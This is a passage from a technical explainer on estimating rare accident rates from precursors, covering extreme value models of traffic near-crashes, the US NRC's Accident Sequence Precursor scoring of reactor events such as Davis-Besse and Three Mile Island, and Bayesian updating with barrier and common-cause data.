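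Songchitruksa and Tarko stress the correlation between predicted and recorded crashes, which is 0.93 when the junction with 387 predicted crashes is left out and 0.22 when it is included. Leaving out the junction with 18 recorded crashes as well lowers the correlation from 0.93 to 0.64. Across the 11 junctions other than the one with 387 predicted crashes, the root-mean-square error is 6.0 crashes. Predicting the average of 4.6 crashes for every junction would have given an error of 4.8, although one needs the crash records to know that average.

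The two worst failures have plausible explanations. At the junction with 387 predicted crashes, queues often backed up into the crossing, so cars crept through just ahead of cross traffic. A one-second PET behind a crawling car is much less dangerous than a one-second PET after a driver runs a red light, but the model treats them alike. Removing the slowest fifth of the crossings didn't solve the problem. At the junction where the model predicted zero crashes and 7 occurred, it rained from 4 to 6 pm on the day of filming, and drivers seem to have left longer gaps during what are normally the riskiest hours.

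In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that 3 to 6 weeks of observation would give intervals as narrow as those from four years of crash counts. But the simulation drew every PET from one fixed distribution. At a real intersection, a longer study would average out the effect of rainy afternoons, but it would still mix PETs from queues with PETs from red-light runners.

They also calculated a return level, which is the negated PET that a junction should exceed once in four years on average. It correlated with crashes at 0.63 across all 12 junctions, including the one with the queues, and had much smaller errors. A return level can be used to rank junctions, but it cannot be converted into an expected number of crashes.

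### Later comparisons

*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) reports similar results for 4,189 lane changes on 29 freeway segments, each observed for about 3 hours. Peaks over threshold used the data better than block maxima and gave more accurate and reliable estimates, at least for such short observation periods. The crash estimates still had such large variances that the study recommends return levels for evaluating freeways.

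In *Applying Extreme Value Models to Surrogate Measures for Traffic Safety Analysis*, Borsos (2019) compared the two methods on the left-turn encounters from Minsk. Block maxima overestimated the crash probability, and peaks over threshold came closer to the historical crash record. In one block-maxima fit to encounters with a TTC below 3.5 seconds, the return period for a crash was about 14 encounters, which implies about two crashes among the 31 such encounters in the footage. The same fit to T2, which also covers encounters without a collision course, gave a return period of 596 encounters. Under peaks over threshold, T2 tended to overestimate crashes and TTC was closer to the record.

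Niu, Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques*, found that neither of the two methods was better overall when they used a single measure at four junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. The better method depended on whether the measure was PET or a modified TTC. Keeping several values per block improved the predictions, especially when there were few extreme conflicts. A threshold that varied with conditions gave more accurate crash estimates than a fixed one, and combining both measures with a varying threshold gave the best overall predictions. Four junctions are few for ranking this many models, because the crash counts used to judge them are noisy.

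Sometimes there are no data to check the prediction against. *Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter from a US research programme on instrumented cars, uses the time before a car would cross the edge of the road as its measure. Drivers made 117 trips along 2.3 miles of freeway near Ann Arbor, and nobody left the road. The fitted curve implied one departure in about two million trips, or 12 a year with the traffic there. The road had 1.8 road-departure crashes a year, so the prediction implies that about 15% of departures end in a crash. The researchers called this very reasonable, but nobody had counted the harmless departures, and many other predictions would have looked just as reasonable.

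### Thresholds, clusters and mixtures

If the threshold is too far from a crash, the fit describes ordinary driving, and if it is too close, too few encounters remain to fit. The usual check is to look for a threshold above which the average excess changes linearly with the threshold and the estimated shape stays constant. People can read plots of these two quantities differently. Borsos settled on thresholds of 4 seconds for TTC and 2 seconds for T2, but having 4 seconds to spare in city traffic is hardly a near-crash.

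Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, tried to make the choice less subjective. They filmed a crossing in Athens for four hours, scored 12 candidate thresholds on several statistical tests, and chose a TTC of 1.013 seconds. This left 54 of 2,348 encounters. They then fitted four models:

| Model | Crashes per year |
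|---|---|
| GEV | 1.90 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0.572 |
| Bayesian generalised Pareto | 0.571 |
| A more flexible family of curves | 0.169 |
| Recorded | 0.571 |

The Pareto models match the crash record too closely for the agreement to count as a test. The Bayesian model's 95% interval, 0.156 to 1.463, is also identical to the interval around the recorded rate. Kalantari and colleagues describe their crash figures as "anchor-calibrated", and the calibration seems to set their level from the crash record. Before calibration, the Pareto model gave each encounter a 2.1% chance of reaching a crash-relevant level, or about 49 such events in four hours. The study does show that the models' estimates differ elevenfold on the same footage.

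Encounters also come in clusters, for example when a group of pedestrians steps out together. Five near-crashes from one group provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than five, so treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Kalantari and colleagues thinned the clusters before fitting. Block maxima reduce the problem without this step because each block keeps only its most extreme value, and nearby values usually fall in the same block. Songchitruksa considers this an advantage over thresholds in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*.

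When conditions change during the day, the standard remedy is to let the model's parameters change too. In Indiana, adding the count of short PETs to the model significantly improved the fit at all 12 junctions. But a better fit to the near-crashes does not necessarily give a better crash estimate. At the junction with the queues, for example, two kinds of encounter have different conversion factors, and moving one curve up and down does not separate them.

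### Near-crashes that exist because somebody reacted

The samples may also leave out the most important encounters. For example, every near-crash in the 100-Car study involved a rapid evasive manoeuvre, such as braking at more than 0.5 g. In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud used extreme value theory to test whether these near-crashes predict the study's rear-end crashes.

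Of 384 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead, only 29 had a good enough radar signal to calculate the lowest TTC. The fitted GEV distribution had a location of −1.21 seconds, a scale of 0.21 and a shape of −0.096. With these values, about 1 near-crash in 4,400 would reach a TTC of zero. The predicted number of crashes was between 0.07 and 0.09, but 14 occurred.

That interval is much too narrow for 29 observations. Changing the shape from −0.096 to 0, which is well within its likely error, raises the prediction to about 1.25 crashes, and a shape of 0.1 raises it to about 4. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap, though probably not all. Jonasson and colleagues also found a more direct reason, which is that all but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while all the usable near-crashes happened at higher speeds.

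*Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* treats this as a problem with the crashes, concluding that these rear-end crashes have little relevance for improving traffic safety. This is reasonable, because most were low-speed bumps. The near-crashes might predict serious rear-end crashes well, but the study had too few serious crashes to find out.

Drivers who never react pose a different problem. If one driver is looking at a phone and the other doesn't react either, the TTC falls to zero and the event never appears among the near-crashes. A fit to the near-crashes therefore estimates only the rate of crashes in which drivers reacted too late or too weakly. In the worked example with a shape of −0.1, suppose drivers who do not react cause one additional crash per 1,000 hours. The true rate is then one crash in about 830 hours instead of 4,800, but the 200 near-crashes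 would look the same.

The Indiana and Minsk studies avoid this kind of selection by measuring encounters from video whether or not anybody reacted. But this method does not account for crashes that have no milder version. If distracted drivers either look up in time or crash, few of the TTCs just above zero will come from them.

### Starting from the driver's mistake

Tarko (2018), in *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts*, derives the tail from a model of drivers instead. A driver at first doesn't notice a hazard and responds after some delay. If the chance of responding in the next instant is constant for a given driver and situation, the delays follow an exponential distribution. If that chance varies between drivers and situations according to a gamma distribution, the delays overall follow a Lomax distribution:

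$$P(\text{delay} > x) = (1+\theta x)^{-k}.$$

The delay starts when the TTC falls below a threshold $x_c$, and the driver crashes if the delay exceeds $x_c$. With $n$ conflicts, the expected number of crashes is $n(1+\theta x_c)^{-k}$, where $(1+\theta x_c)^{-k}$ is the tail probability of a generalised Pareto distribution with shape $1/k$. The shape is always positive, so the estimate can never be zero.

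In theory, the model solves the worst problem in the Indiana results, because a driver who does not react in time is treated as having a long delay, and a crash during the study counts as a delay of at least $x_c$. But this works only if distracted drivers' delays follow the same distribution as everyone else's. Tarko also restricts the data to conflicts with unusually strong braking and jerk, so the sample still depends on drivers reacting.

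The two parameters are hard to estimate together. Tarko (2022), in *Estimating the Conflict-Crash Relationship*, reports that a wide range of pairs of $\theta$ and $k$ fitted equally well but gave considerably different crash probabilities. He therefore fixes $\theta$ at $1/x_c$, a choice he calls arbitrary, and estimates only $k$. The crash probability is then $2^{-k}$. In the worked example, if the 200 excesses follow the shape-0 curve exactly, $k$ is about 6.9 and the method predicts one crash in about 60 hours instead of one in 200 hours.

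Tarko tested the simplification with simulated samples of 100 conflicts, for which the true expected number of crashes was 0.441. For seven of the 11 values of $\theta$ he tried, the 90% interval for $k$ missed the true value, but the interval for the number of crashes always included 0.441. The choice of $\theta$ added less error than chance did. However, the simulated delays came from a Lomax distribution, so the test gives little evidence of what happens if real delays do not follow one.

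### Pooling sites and adding speed

Much recent work uses Bayesian hierarchical models, as Niu and colleagues did. These assume that the parameters at different sites come from a common distribution, so estimates for a site with 30 short PETs also draw on data from the others. Pooling could prevent a shape estimate like the −0.83 in Indiana, but it assumes that sites resemble each other, which extreme value theory was supposed to make unnecessary. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting parameters differ between groups of sites along a corridor. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) estimates the threshold as part of the model.

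Models with two variables can account for severity, which a time margin leaves out. Borsos paired TTC and T2 with relative speed and with a version of Delta-V, the change in velocity that a collision would cause. He found little or no dependence between time and speed in the most extreme encounters, so the closest near-crashes were not necessarily the ones that would have hurt people most. Setting the time margin to zero in such a model gives a predicted distribution of impact severity. Borsos suggests that future research check this distribution against the speeds of real collisions.

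Driverless cars provide a lot of data but few crashes to check the results against. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) uses sensor data from Waymo's cars in an area with no definitive record of crashes, so the researchers fitted the model to part of the data and predicted the number of near misses with margins between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds in the rest. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. This kind of check cannot validate a crash rate, but it can expose a poor fit, and here the fit got worse as the near misses came closer to being crashes.

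*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the TTCs of simulated vehicles whose behaviour comes from machine learning. An engineer could use this to compare junction designs before construction, but the estimated crash rate would depend on how the simulated drivers behave in the last second before a collision, where real driving data are scarcest. Whether the vehicles are real or simulated, *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (2023) describes the relationship between conflicts and observed crashes as a critical research need.

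## How do nuclear regulators score events that stopped short of an accident?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a conversion factor for each event from a model of the barriers at the plant where it occurred. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has used this approach since 1979 because reactor accidents are too rare to fit a regression to, and a failed pump has no time margin to extrapolate.

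### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio cut the flow of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the cooling system opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators misread a rising water level and cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and shut a backup valve behind it. The reactor had been running at low power, and the core was undamaged.

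Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, but this reactor had been running at nearly full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted. After Davis-Besse, engineers at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning went out in time.

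The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the risk of a meltdown by working through possible sequences of failures. In 1978, a review group known as the Lewis Committee asked for the same analysis of real precursors as they occurred. Work on a programme to do this began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on 15 June 1979, eleven weeks after the Three Mile Island accident.

### From a report to a score

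US law requires nuclear plants to report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the conditions assumed in their licence. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. Reporting therefore depends much less on goodwill than it does in aviation's voluntary systems.

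Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports, now about 100 to 200 a year, and keep those that describe problems such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power, a coolant leak or a failed safety system. This step removes about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst removes more with quick calculations based on pessimistic assumptions, then scores the rest using a computer model of the plant involved.

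These models contain event trees, which start from an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Each path ends in safe shutdown or core damage, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along its branches.

To score an event, the analyst marks whatever failed as failed and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failure, including equipment that worked during the event. If the analyst treated that equipment as certain to work, every event short of an accident would score zero. The analyst also estimates the chance that the crew could have repaired or bypassed the failed equipment.

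If an initiating event occurred, regulators score it by its conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability of core damage given that event. Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. In one failure out of 20, the cause also disables the other generator. If both fail, the core is damaged only if a steam-driven pump also fails (1 in 20) and the crew cannot restore power in time (1 in 5), a combined probability of 1 in 100.

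| What happened | Chance of having no diesel | CCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power lost, both diesels started | 0.14% | 0.000014 |
| Outside power lost, one diesel away for maintenance | 2% | 0.0002 |
| Outside power lost, one diesel failed to start | 7% | 0.0007 |
| Outside power lost, both diesels failed | 100% | 0.01 |

The plant has one working diesel in both middle rows, but the score is more than three times higher when the other diesel failed, because of the possibility of common-cause failure. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 20. A real event of the mildest kind occurred at Hope Creek in New Jersey on 23 February 2026. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 25, 2026* (2026), the reactor lost all outside power at full power and shut down automatically, and all the emergency diesels started.

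Often a safeguard is out of order for a while and nothing calls on it. The score is then the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time it was unavailable:

$$\Delta\text{CDP} \approx (f_{\text{degraded}} - f_{\text{normal}}) \times t,$$

where $f$ is the yearly frequency of core damage in each state and $t$ is the time in years. If a broken pump raises the frequency from 1 to 5 in 100,000 per year and stays broken for 92 days, it adds 4 in 100,000 times a quarter of a year, or about 1 in 100,000. Repairing the pump after 9 days would have reduced the score to about 1 in a million.

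Overlapping equipment outages matter even more. Suppose the broken part is a diesel generator with the same effect on risk, and the plant's other diesel is out for maintenance on 5 of the 92 days. If the frequency on those days rises to 2 in 1,000 per year, they add about 2.7 in 100,000 to the risk, nearly three times as much as the other 87 days combined. Analysts therefore search a plant's other reports for failures that overlapped.

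### Thresholds

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a degraded condition counts as a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" if it scores at least 1 in 10,000 on either measure, and "significant" if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC has to report significant precursors to Congress.

The threshold for initiating events can be higher. If the plant's own score for an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or of the condenser, which normally removes the reactor's heat, is above 1 in a million, an initiating event must exceed that score to count as a precursor. This excludes routine shutdowns. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, cutting off part of the plant's outside power. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it is not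 a precursor.

The scores are often coarser than these thresholds suggest. When NRC inspectors have already rated a fault, the programme adopts their colour code, and "White" covers everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, and seven of them have only the "White" label.

### One accident in eleven years

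Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied an early version of the method to events from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors. The table lists the highest-scoring events from that period and several others.

| Date | Reactor | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | Fire in control cables | 0.4 |
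| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instrument failure, loss of feedwater | 0.3 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | Relief valve stuck open | 0.001 |
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | Loss of feedwater, operator error, relief valve failure | 0.01 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Damaged reactor vessel head, possible blockage of emergency cooling | 0.006 |
| July 2024 | South Texas 1 | Loss of outside power | 0.000004 |

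The fire at Browns Ferry started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators cooled it with pumps that normally did other jobs. At Rancho Seco, a failed power supply cut off the main feedwater and made the instruments unreliable. The instruments falsely showed enough water in the steam generator, so the operators were slow to open the emergency valves and the generator boiled dry.

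The Davis-Besse event of 1977 has one of the lowest scores on the NRC's list of significant precursors. Of the 36 events on the list that came before the accident at Three Mile Island, 29 have a higher score. This may be partly because the reactor was at low power. But a model that assumes the emergency cooling has only its usual small chance of failing will also score the event too low if operators in that situation tend to turn the cooling off, as they did at both plants.

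Minarick and Kukielka estimated that severe core damage occurred between 1.7 and 4.5 times per thousand reactor-years. Sattison gives a single figure of 2.3. US reactors of this type had run for roughly 430 reactor-years, so the one accident in that time also works out to about 2.3 per thousand.

This agreement is weak evidence that the method works, because Three Mile Island itself supplies about half of the estimate. A fairer check uses only the other 41 events on the NRC's current list for 1969 to 1979. Their scores add up to about 1.0, so the model implies about one accident from events that all ended safely. That is plausible given that one accident did occur, but a count of 1 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so even a large error could go undetected. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre, wrote in the study's preface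 that the estimate could be two to three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high.

The NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983) describe how the study also derived many of the failure probabilities from the same 169 precursor events, which raises a problem of double counting.

### Why the scores matter more than the count

For 1980 and 1981 the estimate fell to 1.6 per ten thousand reactor-years, about a fourteenth of Sattison's figure for the earlier period. There were 58 precursors in the two years, or roughly 0.4 per reactor-year, the same rate as before, so counting precursors alone would not have shown the improvement after Three Mile Island. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures.

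The weighted estimate is simply the sum of the scores divided by the exposure. If $q_i$ is the score of event $i$ and $T$ the number of reactor-years,

$$\lambda_F \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_i q_i, \qquad \text{relative error from chance} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

If all the scores are equal, the error is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same as for a plain count. If a few events dominate, the error is much larger because the estimate depends on whether those few happened. Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco make up about 85% of the total for 1969 to 1979. Without them, the rate would have been about 7 per ten thousand reactor-years, only about four times the rate for 1980 and 1981. So luck may explain a good part of the fourteenfold fall.

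A few events also dominate the total risk in recent data. Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The count of 74 has a relative error of about 12%. The weighted sum has an error of at least 46%, about the same as a count of five events, even before including errors in the scores themselves. The weighted sum is still the better guide to risk, since a plain count would give a pump that was out of order for three months the same weight as a blackout a hundred times more dangerous.

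### Why the trends are hard to read

Sattison considers it inappropriate to draw overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing how it chose and scored events.

| Year of the events | Change in the models | Change in the screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1981 | One set of event trees for each of the two reactor types, with four initiating events | Reviewers' judgement, guided by six criteria |
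| 1984–1986 | Seven classes of plant | Plants must describe every reactor trip in detail |
| 1987 | More classes of plant | Scores below 1 in a million move out of the main list |
| 1988–1993 | Eight classes, with new assumptions about pump seals | A different NRC office screens the reports, with less emphasis on risk |
| 1994 onwards | 75 models of specific plants | Since the late 1990s, long outages of a single key component count |
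| 2018 onwards | Earthquakes, then high winds from 2020 | |

These changes can produce a trend on their own. The number of precursors fell from 63 in 1987 to 32 in 1988, but the 1987 figure includes 30 events that scored below 1 in a million, and the 1988 figure includes none. Without those events, the 1987 figure would be 33.

The NRC nevertheless concludes that safety has improved greatly since 1969, although it cautions against relying on precursor data alone. It identifies two biases in the early figures. Screening in the 1970s and 1980s usually dropped failures of one safety component when its backup still worked, so the early counts are probably too low and the decline in precursors steeper than recorded. The simplified calculations used until 1992 may also have overstated the risk of some events, in which case the decline in risk was shallower than recorded.

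The decline in serious precursors seems too large for these biases to explain. The NRC's list has 41 significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, 12 from the 1980s, 3 from the 1990s and 1 since then, the damage found at Davis-Besse in 2002. Even if every early score were ten times too high, 13 events from 1969 to 1979 would remain on the list. That is about 30 per thousand reactor-years, compared with about 3 per thousand in the 1990s. The NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial reactor in fiscal year 2025 qualified as an abnormal occurrence, a category that includes any significant precursor.

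Trends within the last decade are much less clear. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors and found a statistically significant change in only one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, which could easily be luck given the number of tests. He reads the lack of any increase as a sign that the plants' risk management is working, but 74 events are too few to rule out a moderate rise. If 37 fell in each half of the decade, a real change of 30% or 40% could easily go unnoticed. He also notes that diesel failures accounted for 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record. The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

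### What the method cannot see

A score covers only the accident sequences in the model. Fire caused the highest-scoring precursor on the NRC's list, yet most of the plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. When a fire causes a shutdown, analysts can score it directly. But if a cooling pump is broken for three months, the added risk includes the chance of a fire that disables the other pumps. For most plants, the analyst has to judge that part of the risk from older studies or the plant's own calculations.

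The programme also depends on what plants have to report, and they usually don't have to report the failure of one component in a system that has a backup. At Waterford, a diesel generator failed a 24-hour test in October 2024 and the plant issued no event report. The failure is among the 2024 precursors only because inspectors rated it. Two such failures at the same time could be serious, but a search of event reports would find neither. Analysts also score some events before the report of an overlapping failure arrives. They don't redo those scores, but they look for the overlap if the later report passes the screening.

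Nobody can check scores this small against accidents. The two largest precursors of 2015 to 2024 each scored between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. They make up 65% of the total, so all 74 precursors add up to between 0.0003 and 0.003 expected accidents. Over that decade's roughly 950 reactor-years, this is at most about 3 per million reactor-years. The absence of accidents rules out only rates above about 3 per thousand, a thousand times higher. The conversion factors therefore rest almost entirely on the model. The parts that describe single components are well supported, because plants regularly test their diesels and pumps and can count the failures. The probabilities of common-cause failures and of mistakes by a crew under stress rest on much less data.

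Some events do not fit into the models. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors, and analysts set aside another 53 events as potentially significant but impractical to analyse or lacking enough information. These 53 add nothing to the estimated risk. Sattison argues that when analysts cannot place a noteworthy event on any event tree, it is a sign that the risk models may be inadequate. The number set aside fell to 12 in 1994 and to none in 1997, as the models became more detailed and the screening changed.

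## How are precursor counts combined with few or no accidents?

Analysts usually combine many precursors with few or no accidents by Bayesian updating. They start with a probability distribution for the unknown rate (the prior) and update it with the data to get a new one (the posterior). This avoids giving a rate of zero to anything that has not yet failed, as simple division would. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often power stations and electricity links suddenly drop off the grid. With simple division, a station or link that had not done so in four years of records would add nothing to the calculated risk, however large it was.

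### Updating a rate and a probability

Suppose an event has happened $n$ times in $T$ years, and let $\lambda$ be its true rate per year. If the events are independent and the rate is constant, $n$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of the data is proportional to $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$. The convenient prior is a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution:

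$$\lambda \mid n \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha+n,\ \beta+T), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha+n}{\beta+T}.$$

The prior therefore acts like $\alpha$ events in $\beta$ earlier years of operation.

A barrier's failure probability $p$ works in much the same way. If the barrier failed $x$ times in $m$ independent demands, $x$ follows a binomial distribution, and the convenient prior is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$:

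$$p \mid x \sim \text{Beta}(a+x,\ b+m-x), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+x}{a+b+m}.$$

Here the prior acts like $a$ earlier failures and $b$ earlier successes.

The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for adding little information beyond the data. It sets $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\beta = 0$ for a rate, and $a = b = 1/2$ for a probability. The estimates are then $(n+\tfrac12)/T$ and $(x+\tfrac12)/(m+1)$.

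The choice of prior matters most when nothing has failed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses $a = b = 1$ to estimate how often a car's sensors fail to detect an intruder, based on 1,000 runs on a test track. With no failures, this prior gives an estimate of about 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 2,000. With two failures, the two estimates differ by only a fifth.

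### Forty precursors and no accident

A hypothetical system has run for 100 years with 40 precursors and no accident. If the analyst ignores the precursors, the Jeffreys estimate is $0.5/100 = 0.0050$ accidents a year. The 90% interval is wide, from about 0.00002 to 0.019.

Now suppose the analyst uses the precursors. Their estimated rate is $40.5/100 = 0.405$ a year. None of the 40 became an accident, so the estimated conversion factor is $0.5/41 = 0.0122$. The product is 0.0049 accidents a year, almost the same as before. For any number of precursors $n$, the estimate is

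$$\frac{n+\tfrac12}{T}\times\frac{\tfrac12}{n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2T}.$$

Four precursors would have given 0.0045 and 4,000 would have given 0.0050. The precursor count cancels, as it does when one simply divides the counts, so the estimate still depends only on the 100 years without an accident.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on road crashes, puts the probability of a crash in a single time step between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million. At the lower figure, a billion steps contain one crash on average, and estimating the probability with a 10% error takes 100 billion steps. The paper proposes adding counterfactual versions of near misses to the data to reduce the error. But the conversion factor from near misses to crashes then comes from the assumptions behind those versions, and more near misses will not correct a mistake in those assumptions.

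### Adding what is known about the barriers

Suppose a precursor in the invented system is a failure of the first barrier, and an accident also requires the second and third barriers to fail. The second barrier failed in 2 of the 40 precursors. The third barrier worked both times but failed once in 200 routine tests, so it has failed once in 202 demands and tests.

The estimated failure probabilities are $2.5/41 = 0.061$ for the second barrier and $1.5/203 = 0.0074$ for the third. If the barriers fail independently, the accident rate is

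$$0.405 \times 0.061 \times 0.0074 \approx 0.00018 \text{ a year},$$

or about 1.8 in 10,000. This is 27 times lower than the estimate without the barrier data. Its relative error has improved much less, from about 140% to 115%, because it depends on only three barrier failures.

Most of the reduction comes from the 200 tests, which the analyst assumes are a good guide to how the third barrier performs in an emergency. With only the two real demands, the failure probability is $0.5/3 = 0.17$ and the accident rate rises back to 0.0041 a year.

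A pump that starts in a routine test may not start in a hot room full of steam during an accident. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) assumes that a safety system generally has different failure probabilities in normal and accident conditions. It links them with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into one. Test results then change the accident estimate by an amount that depends on how closely the analyst thinks the two probabilities are related. But the data provide little evidence about that relationship. In the invented system, there were only two occasions when the third barrier had to work after the second had failed.

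People can also be barriers, but nobody tests them the way equipment is tested. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), hardly any reactor engineers before Three Mile Island thought that a crew could overlook a stuck-open relief valve or would cut back the cooling water when the reactor needed more. An analyst who relied on those engineers would have given the operators a tiny failure probability and estimated an accident rate that was far too low.

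### When one cause disables two barriers

The calculation above also assumes that nothing disables both barriers at once. Let $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the failure probabilities of the second and third barriers, and let $\varphi$ be the fraction of second-barrier failures whose cause also disables the third. The conversion factor is then

$$q = p_2\,[\varphi + (1-\varphi)\,p_3].$$

With $\varphi = 5\%$, the third barrier fails in 5.7% of the cases where the second has failed, instead of 0.74%. The accident rate rises from 1.8 to about 14 in 10,000 a year, and nearly 90% of it comes from the shared cause. Making the third barrier ten times more reliable would reduce the accident rate by only about 11%.

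Engineers call $\varphi$ the beta factor, and it is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare. If other plants have recorded 20 failures of the second barrier, one of which also disabled the third, the 95% confidence interval for $\varphi$ is 0.1% to 25%. The accident rate would then be between about 0.0002 and 0.0063 a year, and the top of that range is higher than the estimate that ignored the barriers. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, compared the beta factor with several other methods on simulated data, because real data on such failures are sparse and come from different plants.

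Timing can have a similar effect without any single cause. Risk models commonly multiply the rate of initiating events by the long-run fraction of time that the protections are unavailable. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that this makes the estimate too optimistic, because the protections can be in a different state when an event occurs than at an arbitrary time. For example, if the third barrier is down 0.74% of the time, but the second barrier fails ten times as often during those periods, the third will be down in about 7% of the second's failures. The accident rate is then about 0.0017 a year.

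| Assumption about the third barrier | Chance that it fails when the second has failed | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| It performs as it did in tests | 0.7% | 0.00018 |
| 5% of second-barrier failures also disable it | 5.7% | 0.0014 |
| The second fails ten times as often while it is down | 6.9% | 0.0017 |
| Only the two real demands count | 17% | 0.0041 |

All four rows use the same 40 precursors.

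### Counting the same failures twice

Nuclear analysts have a different problem, which is that they can overestimate the accident rate by adding up event scores. The NRC scores each event by its conditional core damage probability. In the invented system, a precursor scores $p_2p_3$ if the second barrier held, $p_3$ if only the third held, and 1 if it became an accident. The estimated accident rate is the sum of these scores divided by the years of operation.

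But this estimate is too high. Let $N$ be the number of precursors, $N_2$ the number in which the second barrier failed, and $N_3$ the number of accidents. The sum of the scores is

$$S = (N-N_2)\,p_2p_3 + (N_2-N_3)\,p_3 + N_3.$$

On average $N_2$ is $Np_2$ and $N_3$ is $Np_2p_3$, so the average of $S$ is

$$N p_2 p_3\,(3 - p_2 - p_3).$$

The true expected number of accidents is $Np_2p_3$, so the sum is nearly three times too high. An estimate based on all the precursors, on the second-barrier failures, or on the accidents themselves would be right on average, but the sum is close to the total of all three. For the invented system's record, it gives 0.00032 a year instead of 0.00018. In this simple model the bias grows with the number of barriers, although dropping events with very low scores, as the NRC does, removes part of it.

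Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that the sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the accident rate, and proposed a Bayesian method that uses the barriers' successes as well as their failures. Bier (1993), in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data*, set out methods for estimating the frequency of rare events. Bier and Yi (1995), in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, analyzed barriers that do not fail independently.

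It is hard to tell which method is best in practice, because nobody knows the true rate. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared the simple sum with three alternatives on reactor data from 1990 to 1993. This shows how far the estimates differ but not which is closest to the truth. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) used simulated data, where the true rate is known, but real barriers may not behave like simulated ones.

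The first American precursor study, which covered events from 1969 to 1979, also counted some failures twice, because it took many of its failure probabilities from the same events it was scoring. According to NRC minutes from 1983, it rated each failure of a safety function by the chance that the crew could not have fixed it quickly, then divided the sum of these ratings by the estimated number of demands to get the function's failure probability. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reproduces the list for one function, the emergency supply of feedwater. The list has eight entries, including the closed valves at Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island therefore raised the failure probability used to score other events, and also entered the total as an accident with a score of 1.

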